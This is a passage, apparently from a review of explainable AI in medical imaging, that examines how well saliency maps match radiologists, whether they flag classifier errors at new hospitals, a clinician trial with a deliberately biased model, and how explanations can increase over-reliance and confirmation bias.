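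Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference was on average 27 per cent lower than the second group's. Its hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest point fell inside the outline, was 29 per cent lower. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, probably because its maps are coarse. However, it beat the radiologists on overlap for two of the ten findings.

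A map may match the radiologists poorly because it misrepresents what the model used, or because the model used the wrong part of the image and the map correctly shows this. Maps are most valuable in the second case. Saporta and colleagues point out that the comparison can't distinguish the two cases, and that a hospital might reject a good model because of a bad map.

| | The map reflects the model | The map misrepresents the model |
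|---|---|---|
| The model uses the diseased area | The map marks the disease | A reader may reject a good model |
| The model uses something irrelevant | A reader can discover the fault | The map may happen to mark the disease and hide the fault |

For example, the model in this study detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, but the highest point of the map fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. A researcher could look for the cause by editing the device out of the X-ray. If the model's score falls sharply whatever replaces the device, the map is misleading. If the score hardly changes, the model may rely on something else, such as the area the map marks.

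A map can also match well just because a finding usually appears in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, moved the box that each map produced, for instance to the centre of the image, without changing its size. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position was always correct by the benchmark's loosest standard, because hearts are in nearly the same place in every X-ray. Grad-CAM and a related method beat such controls on only two to four of seven findings in one collection of X-rays and two of eight in another. Radiologists beat them on four to seven.

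Qiu also developed a method that combines a map of the class with a map of unusual-looking areas. In one analysis, its maps matched the radiologists' boxes better than Grad-CAM's did, but agreed less well with how the classifier's output changed when Qiu covered parts of the image. Choosing maps by their overlap with experts' markings can therefore favour maps that are less faithful to the classifier.

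### Warning of errors at a new hospital

Hospitals would like to use saliency maps to detect when a particular prediction is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this without human readers. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then used both models there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. About half to two thirds of the models' positive findings were false alarms.

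They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest covers 40 per cent of the image and contains 60 per cent of the map's total score, the concentration is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If a map that highlights areas outside the chest is a warning sign, maps for correct findings should have higher concentrations than maps for false alarms.

At the training hospital, when a correct finding was paired at random with a wrong one, the correct finding had the more concentrated map in 48 per cent of pairs for the convolutional network and 52 per cent for the transformer, which is about chance. Ranking by the model's confidence was right for about 65 per cent of pairs. Adding concentration to a detector based on confidence never raised this figure by more than about one point. In Vietnam, it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because findings with more concentrated maps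 were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Vietnam.

The Grad-CAM maps failed as a warning even though they had passed a randomisation test. A radiologist might still notice details that a single number doesn't capture, such as a map centred on the wrong lung. But the result is strong evidence against trusting a prediction just because its map covers the chest.

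### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, both alone and with a model's help. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. Everyone first diagnosed two patients unaided, then three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one, according to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*.

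One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The maps therefore showed the fault, and the question was whether clinicians would act on it.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy from about 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
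| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | About −9 points |

Healthcare Dive reports that the 2.3 points heatmaps recovered from the biased predictions were not a significant improvement. The 1.5 points they added to the ordinary predictions are weak evidence of a benefit, because this is an even smaller difference between the same two groups. Better saliency methods would not have solved this problem, because the clinicians already had maps that marked the wrong part of the body. Jabbour's account is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

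Other medical evidence also suggests that maps help doctors little beyond what a model's predictions do. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The improvement from adding predictions was significant, but the further gain from adding maps was not.

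### Over-reliance and confirmation bias

Over-reliance means following a model's advice even when it is wrong. An explanation can increase it by making all advice more persuasive, and people may still score better in a test. Suppose people have to accept or reject 100 answers from a model, 80 of which are right. Without explanations, they accept 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes 64 + 12 = 76 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes 76 + 6 = 82. Their accuracy rises, but they accept 14 wrong answers instead of 8. If only half of the answers were right, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 70 to 62.5 per cent.

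The results on dog breeds fit this pattern. People shown similar training images did best on the normal mix of photographs, where most labels were right, but were among the worst when two thirds were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations generally accepted more labels, except those who saw the map of the conspicuous object. On the altered photographs of dogs, explanations tended to make people agree with the wrong label, because a highlighted body or a picture of a nearly identical breed seemed to support it.

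Studies should report people's accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more willing to agree with the model would have raised their accuracy.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for an existing belief, can also mislead people who use saliency maps. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may take a bright patch on the lung as confirmation, although the model's map for another disease might mark the same patch. A hospital can guard against this by asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the prediction, and by showing the maps for the main alternatives side by side. A trial could then measure how often the explanation changes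 a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and how often it does the reverse.
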